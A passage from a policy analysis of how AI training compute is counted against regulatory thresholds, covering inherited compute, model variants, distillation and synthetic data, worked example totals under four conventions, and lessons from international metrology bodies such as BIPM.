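If inherited compute is counted, the model's total passes 10^25 FLOP when the French company trains it. If each company counts only the compute it used itself, none comes close to that threshold, even though the final model has had more than twice as much training as the Chinese one. The exception for a developer's own releases doesn't change either result, because each company starts from another developer's model.

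Who is responsible depends on what the Commission means by the "original model". If it means the model each company received, all three modifications used less than a third of its training compute and none of the modifiers is a provider, so nobody is clearly responsible for the systemic risk of a model at 1.32 × 10^25 FLOP. If it means the Chinese model, the French and South Korean companies both become providers. The guidelines don't cover models modified by several companies in turn. Pistillo and Villalobos avoid part of the problem by adding up several rounds of fine-tuning, though they don't discuss rounds by different companies.

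Only the EU's threshold matters at this scale, because California and South Korea set theirs at 10^26. The EU's threshold also applies to foreign companies that put their models on the EU market. A developer can avoid being the provider by clearly barring others from distributing or using its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission holds that company responsible, even though it may know very little about the earlier training.

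The South Korean company also needs reliable figures from three other companies. The Commission's 30% margin of error on the Chinese total is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as the American company's entire contribution.

The better rule is to include inherited compute in a model's total but base responsibility on what each company added. If only new compute counts, the total is a poor guide to capability. Counting inherited compute without a separate test of responsibility would burden anyone who makes a small change to a large model. To make the rule workable, developers could publish a running total of compute with the weights, and anyone who modifies the model would update that total. The responsibility test should also compare all the additions since the first model with that model's compute, so that it covers a series of modifications that are each just under a third of that amount.

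### Variants and model families

Developers also make many versions of their own models, such as chat and coding versions of the same base model. If several of them exceed a threshold, the Frontier Model Forum proposes that the developer report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. It argues that assessing every variant would be extremely expensive and add little information. The developer could choose the best variant using public or private benchmarks, its own overall judgement or other specified criteria.

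This would save a lot of work, but the variant that scores best on general tests may not be the most dangerous. A version fine-tuned on virology could have lower average scores than the main chat model and still be more useful to someone making a weapon. The Forum allows for extra reports on variants of special interest, such as widely deployed ones, but lets the developer decide whether to write them. A regulator would need the power to request these reports.

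California requires a new transparency report for each "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides what counts as substantial, so two companies could treat the same update differently.

The Commission's broad definition of a model can also put a model over the threshold by combining the compute of separate variants. Suppose a provider trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses 8 × 10^23 on a chat version and another 8 × 10^23 on a coding version. Each version totals 9.8 × 10^24, just below the threshold. If both versions count as part of one model's life, as the guidelines suggest, the combined total is 1.06 × 10^25, just above it. Separate totals are more sensible, because the coding version gains nothing from training done only on the chat version. A developer could list the shared base compute and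 each variant's own compute without having to run a full safety assessment on every variant.

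## Synthetic data and distillation

A developer can also build on another model without taking its weights, by training on its outputs. One way is to use synthetic data, such as model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Another is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. In both cases, some of the new model's ability comes from the compute that went into the other model, and counting conventions differ on how much of that compute to include.

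### Learning from text and learning from probabilities

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, a teacher model might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and all other tokens combined 3%. To generate text, the software picks each token at random according to these probabilities.

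In the strict form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities, which researchers call soft labels. For a question about the capital of Australia, it learns that Canberra is the answer and that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Paris. A student that trains on the teacher's text is usually given only the word "Canberra".

The two methods are closer than they look. With soft labels, the student's loss at one position is

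L = −Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v)

The sum runs over all tokens v, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each. When the student trains on the teacher's text instead, the loss is −log p_S(v) for the one token the teacher picked. The teacher picks each token with probability p_T(v), so over many samples this loss averages out to the first one. Training on a teacher's unfiltered text is therefore a noisier kind of distillation. Filtering changes this, because a developer who keeps only the correct answers trains the student on better examples than the teacher's average output.

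A rule that counts soft labels and exempts text can give very different totals for two methods that teach nearly the same thing.

### Three costs

Human-written text requires compute only when a model trains on it. Erben and colleagues point out that synthetic data also requires compute at two earlier stages, training the model that generates the data and running it. Epoch AI divides the compute for distillation in the same way.

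For example, suppose a teacher model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. It supplies soft labels for a student model with 7 billion parameters, which trains on 2 trillion tokens.

| Cost | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Running the teacher | 2 × 70 billion × 2 trillion | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Training the student | 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 |

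The student's total is 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP if only its own training counts, 3.6 × 10^23 if running the teacher also counts, and 6.7 × 10^24 if everything counts. The largest figure is about 80 times the smallest.

Running the teacher takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters. With generated text, the compute also depends on how much of the text the developer discards. If the teacher generates only a tenth of the student's 2 trillion tokens and the developer keeps all of its output, running the teacher takes 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. If the developer keeps one answer in ten, the figure goes back up to 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

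### What the European and academic rules include

The European Commission counts the forward passes used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, including data the developer discards. It exempts public synthetic data and the training of "parent" models used in distillation. It doesn't mention soft labels, but its general rule seems to cover the compute used to produce them.

The Commission also exempts failed experiments in generating synthetic data if the developer discards the results. In the Commission's example, a developer who keeps 10 samples out of 100 must count the compute used to generate all 100. Oddly, a developer who keeps none may not have to count any of it, but one who keeps three samples out of a million would presumably have to count the compute for the whole million.

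Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to produce reusable synthetic data, both for training the model that wrote it and for running that model. They compare generating it to preparing any other dataset. They also argue that filtering makes the compute per example inconsistent, because the same kept answer might be the best of 10 or the best of 100. This is a problem for an outsider estimating the compute from the finished dataset, but a developer who generated the data needs only a log of how many tokens the model wrote. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the preamble to the EU's AI Act explicitly lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, which is hard to reconcile with their recommendation.

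The study does count the compute used to run a teacher that supplies soft labels, on the grounds that such signals depend on the student's current state, so another training run can't easily reuse them. This is true if the teacher grades text that the student has just written. But if the teacher processes a fixed set of documents, its probabilities don't depend on the student, and a developer could save them and train a second student on them. By the study's own test, those soft labels should be exempt. Its annex lists distillation among the open problems.

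Casper and colleagues would count the training of the developer's own teacher model, because it is integral to the student model's abilities. They would also count data the developer buys and queries it sends to outside models.

| Cost | Commission, for 10^25 | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | Out | Out, unless teacher and student train each other | In for the developer's own teacher; out for another developer's free, open one |
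| Running the teacher to write text | In, including discarded text; out if the text is public | Out if the text is reusable | In, unless others released the text for free |
| Running the teacher for soft labels | Not named; in by the general rule | In | In |
| Training the student | In | In | In |

The Commission's narrower count for its 10^23 figure probably excludes the compute used to generate text in advance, but it is unclear whether it includes the compute used to produce soft labels. Including soft labels would move the student in the example above from below 10^23 to well above it.

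### What American law says

New York briefly had a distillation rule based on the cost of compute rather than a count of it. As first signed, the RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to DLA Piper (2025). A client alert on JD Supra describes distillation under that law as using a larger model "or the output therefrom" to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, so the clause covered training on generated text as well as on soft labels.

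This clause based a student model's legal status on its teacher's, so nobody had to decide how much of the teacher's compute to count toward the student's total. It also covered much smaller training runs. Erben and colleagues equate 10^25 FLOP with a training cost of about $7 million, so $5 million would buy roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fourteenth of New York's main threshold.

Cooley reports that the legislature removed the distillation clause, and the amended definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) doesn't mention distillation. Like California's definition, it counts later changes to "a preceding foundation model", but a student with its own parameters isn't a modified version of its teacher, so the most natural reading excludes the teacher's training. It is less clear whether the compute used to run the teacher counts. A regulator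 could call it part of the training run if the teacher supplies soft labels while the student trains, but that would be hard to justify for text that the teacher wrote months earlier. DLA Piper notes that California's law never had a distillation clause.

Earlier federal rules were no clearer. Epoch AI says that the compute count in Executive Order 14110 didn't include synthetic data generation. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* says that the withdrawn AI Diffusion rule counted fine-tuning but left out "the collection and curation of the input training data", and doesn't mention generated data. A developer would probably have argued that generating a dataset counts as collecting it, although collecting existing text takes far less compute than generating new text with a large model.

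### How much compute is involved

DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, was an early success for distillation. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Counting only that 3% makes DistilBERT look far weaker than it is, while adding BERT's training brings its total to at least 103% of BERT's, even though DistilBERT is the weaker model.

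For phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on an unusually large share of synthetic data, Epoch AI estimates the compute used to generate that data at about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. The figure can only be approximate, because OpenAI's GPT-4o generated much of the data and OpenAI hasn't published that model's size. It is also unclear whether the budget includes generation. For a model whose own training took 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP if the budget includes generation, which is above the EU's threshold, and 9.75 × 10^24 FLOP if it doesn't, which is below the threshold.

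Epoch AI leaves synthetic data generation out of its estimates of training compute, so its figures for models like phi-4 are not comparable with totals under the Commission's rule.

In 2025, Meta distilled the smaller models in its Llama 4 family from a much larger teacher called Behemoth. By Meta's figures, Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters for each token, and Maverick, one of the students, uses 17 billion. Running Behemoth on a token takes 576 billion operations, and training Maverick on the same token takes 102 billion. If a developer ran such a teacher separately on all of the student's data, the total would be 6.6 times the compute used to train the student. To keep that total under the EU's threshold, the student's training would have to use less than about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A rule that exempts the teacher's training but counts the compute used to run it can therefore close much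 of the loophole that the exemption creates.

Epoch AI notes that Maverick was "codistilled", meaning that teacher and student trained at the same time. The teacher's forward passes on shared data were therefore part of its own training and also produced the student's soft labels. A developer could argue that these passes required no extra compute and fall under the exemption for training parent models. A common standard would have to close this gap, for example by counting every forward pass whose output the student learned from toward the student's compute.

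Newer methods also generate more than text. Moonshot used models to produce whole practice environments for Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and grading criteria. Other developers use models to filter data or to add reasoning steps to existing problems. The Commission's rule on "samples" is hard to apply to any of these methods. For example, a model that filters a billion web pages generates almost no data but uses a lot of compute.

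### One teacher and many students

Counting the teacher's training compute raises the problem of how to divide it among the students. For example, a developer might train a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and distil it into several students, each of which takes another 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Counting all of the shared compute toward every student gives each one 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Ten students would then total 5.2 × 10^26, although the developer used only 7 × 10^25. Adding up models to get a company's or a country's compute would therefore produce totals that are much too high.

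Equal division avoids double counting, but each student's total then depends on the number of students. With five students, each has 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds the EU's threshold, while with ten, each has 7 × 10^24 and falls below it. The developer could therefore bring the first five below the threshold by training five unneeded ones.

Dividing by use has a similar flaw. If 1% of the tokens the teacher ever produces go to a student and the rest go to paying customers, the student's share is 5 × 10^23. The longer the teacher stays on sale, the smaller this figure becomes, even though the student hasn't changed.

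Dividing a teacher's compute among its students and customers makes little sense for a threshold meant to track capability, because a student doesn't become less capable when the teacher gets another student or customer. Counting all of it toward each student gives a stable number but ranks every student above its teacher. The Commission's exemption is easier to defend than either method. Developers could make up for what it leaves out by naming the teacher and reporting its compute separately. A regulator could then look more closely at a small student of a very large teacher. New York's original clause would have had much the same effect.

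Training a teacher model can also add little to the total. DeepSeek-V3 learned from R1, which was itself built on V3's base model, and R1's additional training took only about 5% of V3's chip time. Counting the shared base twice would roughly double V3's total, even though the base was trained only once. Casper and colleagues criticise DeepSeek for reporting direct costs of less than $6 million for V3 without including the cost of R1. Their criticism has more force for the experiments behind R1, which the 5% doesn't cover.

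### Bought data and paid services

The Commission's rule applies to any non-public synthetic data, whoever generated it. A developer who buys a dataset therefore needs to know which model wrote it, how large that model was and how much text the supplier threw away. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers written by 17 models, many of them closed models whose compute is unknown. UltraFeedback is public and so exempt in the EU, but a private dataset made the same way would not be. The buyer may not know that a dataset is synthetic, since people paid to write examples can use a chatbot.

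Erben and colleagues warn against treating data differently depending on whether a company generates or buys it. They prefer to exempt both kinds, though counting both would also be consistent. Counting only in-house generation would encourage developers to outsource it.

Outputs from another company's paid service raise a similar problem. The customer knows from the bill how many tokens it received but not how many operations each one took. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on context and the market value of compute, but price can be a very poor guide. Suppose a developer spends $2 million on outputs at $10 per million tokens and receives 200 billion tokens. Generating them took 4 × 10^22 FLOP if the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, or 1.6 × 10^23 if it uses 400 billion. Converting the $2 million to compute at $7 million per 10^25 FLOP gives 2.9 × 10^24, which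 is 18 to 70 times too high. The estimate is too high partly because the price also covers profit and idle chips, and partly because chips generate text far less efficiently than they train.

Service providers could solve this by publishing a rounded figure for operations per token, though that would reveal something about the size of their models, which many keep secret. A standard could instead set a fixed number of operations per token for buyers to use when they can't find out the actual figure, as the Commission does for unknown totals in its one-third rule.

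Casper and colleagues also note that machine-written data takes a lot of compute but is cheaper than human-written data, which takes none. A developer near a compute threshold could therefore lower its compute total by hiring writers. Casper and colleagues propose separate thresholds for compute and cost, so that a developer who stays below one may still reach the other. A cost threshold would also help with bought data, because the invoice is easy to audit.

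### Data that becomes public later

Publishing a dataset can remove the compute used to generate it from a model's EU total. The Commission doesn't specify when the data has to be public. A developer might generate data privately, train on it and publish it on the day the model comes out. If the exemption then applied, the model's total would fall without any change to the model. If somebody withdrew a public dataset after other developers had trained on it, the totals for their models could rise.

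The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that public synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. That is a good reason to exempt a developer who collects pages from the web, but not one who generated the data and has the records. Casper and colleagues make an exception for a developer's own recent releases, such as those from the six months before work on the model began, which would partly solve this problem. A simpler rule would exempt only other people's data and fix its status on the day training starts.

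### The dispute between American and Chinese developers

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still distilling American models. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it used the episode to argue for export controls on chips.

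These are claims by competitors, and outsiders can't check the account records behind them. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge in material published with its 2025 R1 paper in *Nature*. It said it hadn't deliberately included text from OpenAI's models in the last phase of V3's pre-training, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers those models had generated. Critics of the American companies pointed out that those companies had trained on other people's writing without permission.

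Generating the disputed text would take little compute. If each of the 16 million exchanges had 5,000 tokens and the model used 200 billion parameters per token, the total would be about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3% of the EU's threshold. Both assumptions are guesses, but even ten times as much compute would be only 3% of the threshold. The Commission's rule would add the generation compute to the student's total, while Erben and colleagues' rule would add nothing because the text is reusable.

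American negotiators might find that unacceptable, since their companies' complaint is that a rival gets the benefit of an expensive model for very little compute. They could ask for the teacher's training to count, which would add far more to the total than the text itself. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to refuse. Leading Chinese developers mostly publish their weights, while leading American ones mostly sell access. If a standard counted the training of closed teachers but exempted open ones, as Casper and colleagues do with free resources, American companies could learn from Chinese models without counting the teacher's training, but Chinese companies couldn't do the same with most leading American models.

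Export rules had a similar gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. That requirement didn't cover the text customers received from those models, so a foreign developer could train its own model on the text without anyone exporting the weights.

Negotiators would find it harder to agree on reporting than on arithmetic. A Chinese company that itemised tokens from an American service could be admitting in writing that it had broken the service's terms. It would probably leave the item out, and a check of its total would not detect so small an omission. Negotiators could avoid this by having developers report one figure for all text from outside models, without naming the models or the terms of access. They could also exempt such text below a small share of the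 total, which would probably cover most of the disputed cases. Either choice would leave courts and trade officials to settle the argument about permission, but American companies might see it as official acceptance of what they call theft.

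## One model counted under several rules

The simplest way to compare the conventions is to apply them all to one training log, in this case for an invented model. The model has 100 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token. Its developer also trained a 400-billion-parameter teacher model, which wrote some of the training text. The table gives compute in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU's threshold is 10 and California's is 100.

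| Item | What the developer did | Calculation | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Trained the model on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion | 9.0 |
| Recomputation | Repeated the forward pass during pre-training to save memory | 2 × 100 billion × 15 trillion | 3.0 |
| Rollouts | Had the model write 5 trillion tokens of answers | 2 × 100 billion × 5 trillion | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | Trained the model on 1 trillion of those tokens | 6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion | 0.6 |
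| Private synthetic data | Had the teacher write 5 trillion tokens | 2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion | 4.0 |
| Teacher training | Trained the teacher on 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 400 billion × 20 trillion | 48.0 |
| Reward-model training | Trained a reward model of 100 billion parameters on 830 billion tokens | 6 × 100 billion × 830 billion | 0.5 |
| Discarded branch | Abandoned an earlier version after 8.3 trillion tokens | 6 × 100 billion × 8.3 trillion | 5.0 |

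The total is 71.1, and pre-training is about an eighth of it. The example assumes that ordinary software checks nearly all the rollouts, for instance by running the code the model wrote. If the reward model scored all 5 trillion tokens instead, that would add 1.0.

### Four totals

The next table applies the four documents to this log. A dash means the item adds nothing. A dagger marks an entry that depends on interpretation, usually because the document doesn't name the item.

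| Item | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | Commission, for 10^25 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Recomputation | – | –† | – | 3.0 |
| Rollouts | 0 or 1.0† | 1.0† | 1.0† | 1.0† |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 0.6† | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Private synthetic data | –† | – | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Teacher training | –† | – | –† | 48.0 |
| Reward-model training | –† | – | – | 0.5† |
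| Discarded branch | – | – | –† | 5.0 |
| **Total** | **9.6 or 10.6** | **10.6** | **14.6** | **71.1** |

The Frontier Model Forum doesn't mention rollouts, but under its rules the model is above the EU's threshold only if they are counted. The Forum's reason for leaving out discarded branches doesn't apply to rollouts, because the final model learns from them. Rollouts also make up 9.4% of the 10.6 total, which is too much to leave out under the Forum's 5% allowance for simplifications.

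A developer could also argue for counting only the rollouts that the model trained on. Those are a fifth of the tokens, so they add 0.2 and bring the total to 9.8, again below the threshold. The annex by Erben and colleagues gives some support to this reading, because it excludes operations whose outputs are "never used as inputs to gradient computations affecting the deployed model". Rejected answers seem to fit that description, but some training methods compare each answer's score with the average of a group, so even a rejected answer affects the update. The total under the annex could therefore be 9.8 or 10.6, depending on the training method.

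Two more of the study's rules change the figure. Reinforcement learning accounts for 1.6 of the 10.6, or 15%. That is within the 20% allowance for minor activities, so a developer might report 9.0 unless the regulator asked for more. Averaging the two estimation methods raises the figure. A hardware-based estimate that included the recomputation would be 13.6, and its geometric mean with 10.6 is 12.0.

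The European Commission's total of 14.6 is clearly above the threshold, since even with the 30% error margin, the lowest figure the developer could report is 11.2. The Commission doesn't mention rollouts, but they fit its rule on private synthetic data, which also covers discarded samples. Publishing the teacher's text would lower the total to 10.6, and publishing the rollouts as well could lower it to 9.6.

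The dagger on teacher training matters more. The Commission exempts the training of "parent" models used in distillation, but this teacher generated text and supplied no soft labels. If that doesn't count as distillation, the general rule could add the teacher's 48 and raise the total to 62.6. This reading is unlikely, because the Commission asks developers to count only the forward passes that generated synthetic data.

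The highest total is more than seven times the lowest, and teacher training accounts for 78% of the difference. If the teacher were another company's free, open model, the total under Casper and colleagues' rules would be 23.1, or 2.4 times the lowest total. Rollouts account for less than 2% of the difference, but the model passes the threshold on the narrow count only if they are included.

The choice of convention also affects when the developer knows it must notify the authorities. Erben and colleagues expect developers to know one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins. That is realistic for this model under the Commission's rules, because the synthetic data and the planned pre-training already total 13.0. Under the narrow boundary, the model passes 10 only during reinforcement learning, and the developer may not have set the budget for that stage when pre-training starts.

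### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He added that these included some models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some models took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's later clarification that the figure includes post-training.

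Neither account gives a total for any named model or mentions a counting convention. If every item for the invented model were ten times as large, pre-training and reinforcement-learning updates would total 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which fits McCandlish's description. Adding rollouts would raise the total to 1.06 × 10^26, which no longer fits. Both totals include post-training. Under the Commission's rules, the total would be 1.46 × 10^26.

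Several other items could change Anthropic's figure. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, suspects that Anthropic continues pre-training existing models and that one version of Claude Opus was partly distilled from the larger Mythos 5. If so, the total for a new version depends on whether it includes the earlier training and the compute used to run or train Mythos 5. Synthetic data and discarded branches could also matter, but McCandlish's clarification about post-training doesn't cover them.

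Numerical precision is a further uncertainty. Nesov had guessed that the early Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. After the disclosure, Nesov revised those assumptions to 450 billion and 60, which lowers the total to 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP under the standard formula. Nesov also now guesses that the training was in 16-bit, though the disclosure doesn't establish the format. If Anthropic had converted 8-bit operations to 16-bit equivalents, a run of 1.5 × 10^26 8-bit operations would appear as 7.5 × 10^25.

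"Most" also allows for exceptions. Nesov thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10^26 and that several versions of Opus did not. The counting convention matters less for models far below the limit. A model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP on the narrow count and the same mix of work as the invented model would have 4.6 × 10^25 under the Commission's rules, which is well below California's threshold and well above the EU's.

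By the count Anthropic disclosed, most of its 2026 models aren't "frontier models" under California's law, and the often-repeated figure of 10^27 FLOP for leading models is too high for them. The counting method can therefore determine whether even a leading company's model is a "frontier model", if its training compute is close to 10^26 FLOP.

McCandlish also argued that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some capable models. IT之家 reports that McCandlish defended Anthropic's proposal of 10^25 and expected it to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures. A low count for its own models supports its case for a lower threshold, so the missing convention weakens the evidence. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even this much put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, since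 laboratories usually keep such figures secret.

On the same day, Anthropic published a different measurement, its pre-training loss over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). This loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and it can't be converted into a compute total without knowing how efficient the training was.

### Epoch AI's public database

Outsiders can use Epoch AI's database to compare training compute across companies, but its method can also be read in more than one way. According to its documentation, Epoch AI includes pre-training and any pre-trained base models used as components in the total, and lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column. It classifies training as fine-tuning if the developer calls it that, or if it clearly reuses a pre-trained model in a separate stage. Reinforcement learning seems to meet the second condition,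 so the invented model's main entry could be 9.0.

In its newsletter, however, Epoch AI describes its estimates as the sum of pre-training and post-training, without ancillary work such as generating synthetic data. That gives 9.6. Neither description mentions rollouts, which would raise the total to 10.6. To know whether the model passed 10^25, a reader would have to check how Epoch AI handled that entry.

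For closed models, though, missing information is usually a bigger problem than the choice of counting rule. Epoch AI gives its estimates 90% confidence intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. Even the narrowest interval around an entry of 9.6 would run from 3.2 to 29, which includes every total in the table except 71.1. Its estimate for GPT-4 has the widest interval because it relies on second-hand reports of the training time and hardware.

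When Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, it uses a curve fitted to models with known compute, ideally ones with similar algorithmic efficiency. If a developer's methods were unusually efficient, its models would score better than others with the same compute, and the estimate would be too high. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, which is when this method fails.

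### The case for itemised totals

If the invented model's developer published only a total of 9.6, nobody could work out the Commission's 14.6 from it. If the developer published the figures for all eight items, anyone could calculate the total under any of the four conventions. Negotiators could therefore agree on which items developers should report before agreeing on which ones count toward the total.

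Itemising would also distinguish models with the same total. A second developer could reach 14.6 by training a 146-billion-parameter model on 16.7 trillion human-written tokens, with no reinforcement learning. This model would tie with the invented model under the Commission's rules but have about 40–50% more compute under the Forum's. The invented model may still be better at reasoning because of its reinforcement learning. Its itemised statement would also show that it had a teacher with more than five times its pre-training compute.

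Existing proposals include some of the necessary records. Erben and colleagues want developers to keep the cluster specifications for each training phase, measured utilisation, training time, model architecture and the assumptions behind the estimate. Ideally, developers would also provide a formula for each phase so that a regulator could repeat the calculation.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing work. Their example log records the type of work, chip, chip-hours, model and data for each job. They intend it for tracking how a company divides its compute between research and customers, but the same records could be sorted by model to find one model's total. They think the basic version would be too easy to manipulate if companies were under pressure to slow down, and estimate that stronger audits could limit the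 error to about 6%.

Anthropic has already published a company-wide breakdown of its compute. The breakdown is one of three measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor all three. Like Dean and Larsen's proposal, this doesn't replace a count for each model, because a share of the company's chips can't be compared with a legal threshold in FLOP without knowing which model the chips were used for and how efficiently they ran.

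The main objection to itemising is that it reveals more of a developer's recipe. The ratio of synthetic data to pre-training, for example, could help a competitor decide where to use its own compute. Developers could give the parameter and token counts to a regulator in confidence and publish only the compute for each item, though competitors would still learn something from that.

A shorter disclosure, covering only pre-training, reinforcement-learning updates, rollouts and private synthetic data, would be enough to calculate three of the four totals for the invented model. Only Casper and colleagues' total needs the other four items. If Anthropic published the four figures in the shorter disclosure for its models closest to 10^26, outsiders could tell which of them would exceed California's threshold under the Commission's way of counting.

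## How measurement bodies make numbers comparable

Two auditors who apply the same convention to the same complete, itemised log might still get different totals. To find out how well laboratories agree, national measurement institutes have several of them measure the same thing separately and then publish how far apart their results are. The American institute, NIST, and the Chinese one, NIM, already do this together for the kilogram.

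### The Metre Convention

Seventeen states, including France, Germany, Russia and the United States, signed the Metre Convention in Paris on 20 May 1875. The treaty's purpose was to create the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), according to BIPM's *The Metre Convention*. BIPM's laboratories are still on the edge of Paris.

The member states, now 69, meet every four to six years as the General Conference on Weights and Measures, where each has one vote. Between meetings, an 18-member International Committee directs the Bureau. The Conference elects the committee's members by secret ballot. No two may have the same nationality, and they don't represent their governments. Member states pay according to the United Nations scale of contributions, with a minimum and a maximum. Most decisions need an absolute majority of the states voting, but a single objection can block a budget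 increase, according to a compendium of the Bureau's rules (BIPM, 2018). The budget for 2025 was about €14.7 million, roughly the cost of two training runs at the EU's threshold.

Members of the Metre Convention don't have to use metric units at home. The United States signed it in 1875 and still sells petrol by the gallon. A country could likewise help define training compute without putting a compute threshold in its own law.

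### How members change a definition

Until 20 May 2019, a kilogram was the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder in a vault at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. In 2018, the General Conference on Weights and Measures voted to replace that definition with one that fixes the value of the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics. Any laboratory with the right apparatus can now produce a kilogram without access to the cylinder.

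Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026) recall in *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* that the eight measurements used to fix the constant for the new definition were statistically inconsistent. The experts went ahead with the definition anyway, but asked institutes to calibrate weights against an agreed average until the experiments matched better. A compute convention could likewise start with a provisional rule and a schedule for testing it.

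Members also vote on conventions that no experiment could prove correct, such as the permitted gap between official time and time based on the Earth's rotation. Since 1972, timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds to keep that gap within 0.9 seconds. On 15 October 2026 the Conference raised the limit to one hour, starting on 20 May 2027, which in practice ends leap seconds. *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒* (罗, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the reason as disruption to transport, energy and telecommunications.

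Preparing for the states' vote took about three years. A task group formed in 2023 consulted users and drafted a resolution, which the International Committee then endorsed. At fourfold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training runs increases 64-fold in that time. A compute convention would therefore need a working group that could revise the details without waiting for the next conference.

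### Accepting another country's certificates

Suppose a Chinese company sells an American factory a pressure gauge with a certificate from a Chinese laboratory. Unless the factory has a reason to trust the certificate, it will pay to have the gauge tested again. To solve this problem, directors of national measurement institutes signed a mutual recognition arrangement in Paris on 14 October 1999. NIST's *Information about the International Comparisons Database* confirms that the American institute signed that day.

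Each institute declares what it can measure and how accurately. It takes part in comparison exercises, and experts from other institutes review its declarations and quality system. Approved declarations go into a public database with the comparison results, and participating institutes then recognise one another's certificates for those measurements. By 2016 the database had almost 1,400 comparisons and over 24,000 declared capabilities, according to CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016).

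The institutes' directors sign this arrangement, which isn't a treaty between governments. An agreement to compare compute counts could take the same form and avoid ratification, although a government could still tell its institute not to sign.

The system depends on three ideas:

- **Traceability** means that a measurement links back to the definition of its unit through an unbroken chain of comparisons, each with a known uncertainty. A shop's scale links to a test weight, the test weight to a national standard, and the national standard to the definition of the kilogram.
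- **Measurement uncertainty** is a statement of how far the result might be from the true value. A standard uncertainty is one standard deviation, and laboratories often double it to get a range of about 95% confidence.
- **A reference material** is a sample with a well-established property, such as blood serum with a known cholesterol level. A laboratory tests the sample to check whether its own method gives the right answer.

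Specialists still disagree about how to define measurement uncertainty, though this hasn't stopped laboratories from comparing results. The minutes of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), *Session I of the 115th meeting* (2026), record that the editors of the international vocabulary of metrology couldn't get wide agreement on a new definition, so they kept the old one.

### Ten laboratories and a kilogram

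Ten institutes took part in the latest kilogram comparison, which ran from September 2024 to December 2025. To join, each needed a standard uncertainty below 200 micrograms and a peer-reviewed description of its experiment. Most used a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force. NIM used a related device, the joule balance, and three institutes calculated the mass of a silicon sphere from the number of atoms in it.

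Each institute measured one or two of its own 1 kg weights and sent them to the Bureau, which compared all of them with the same reference standards. The institutes checked their weights before and after the trip to see whether the mass had changed on the way. Stock and colleagues then calculated a reference value by averaging the results, weighting each by 1/u², where u is its standard uncertainty. NIST's result received about 22% of the total weighting and NIM's about 5%, because NIST's uncertainty was less than half of NIM's.

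| Institute | Difference from reference value (micrograms) | Standard uncertainty of the difference (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|
| BIPM | −7.0 | 35.5 |
| Canada (NRC) | +20.2 | 9.9 |
| China (NIM) | −21.5 | 28.6 |
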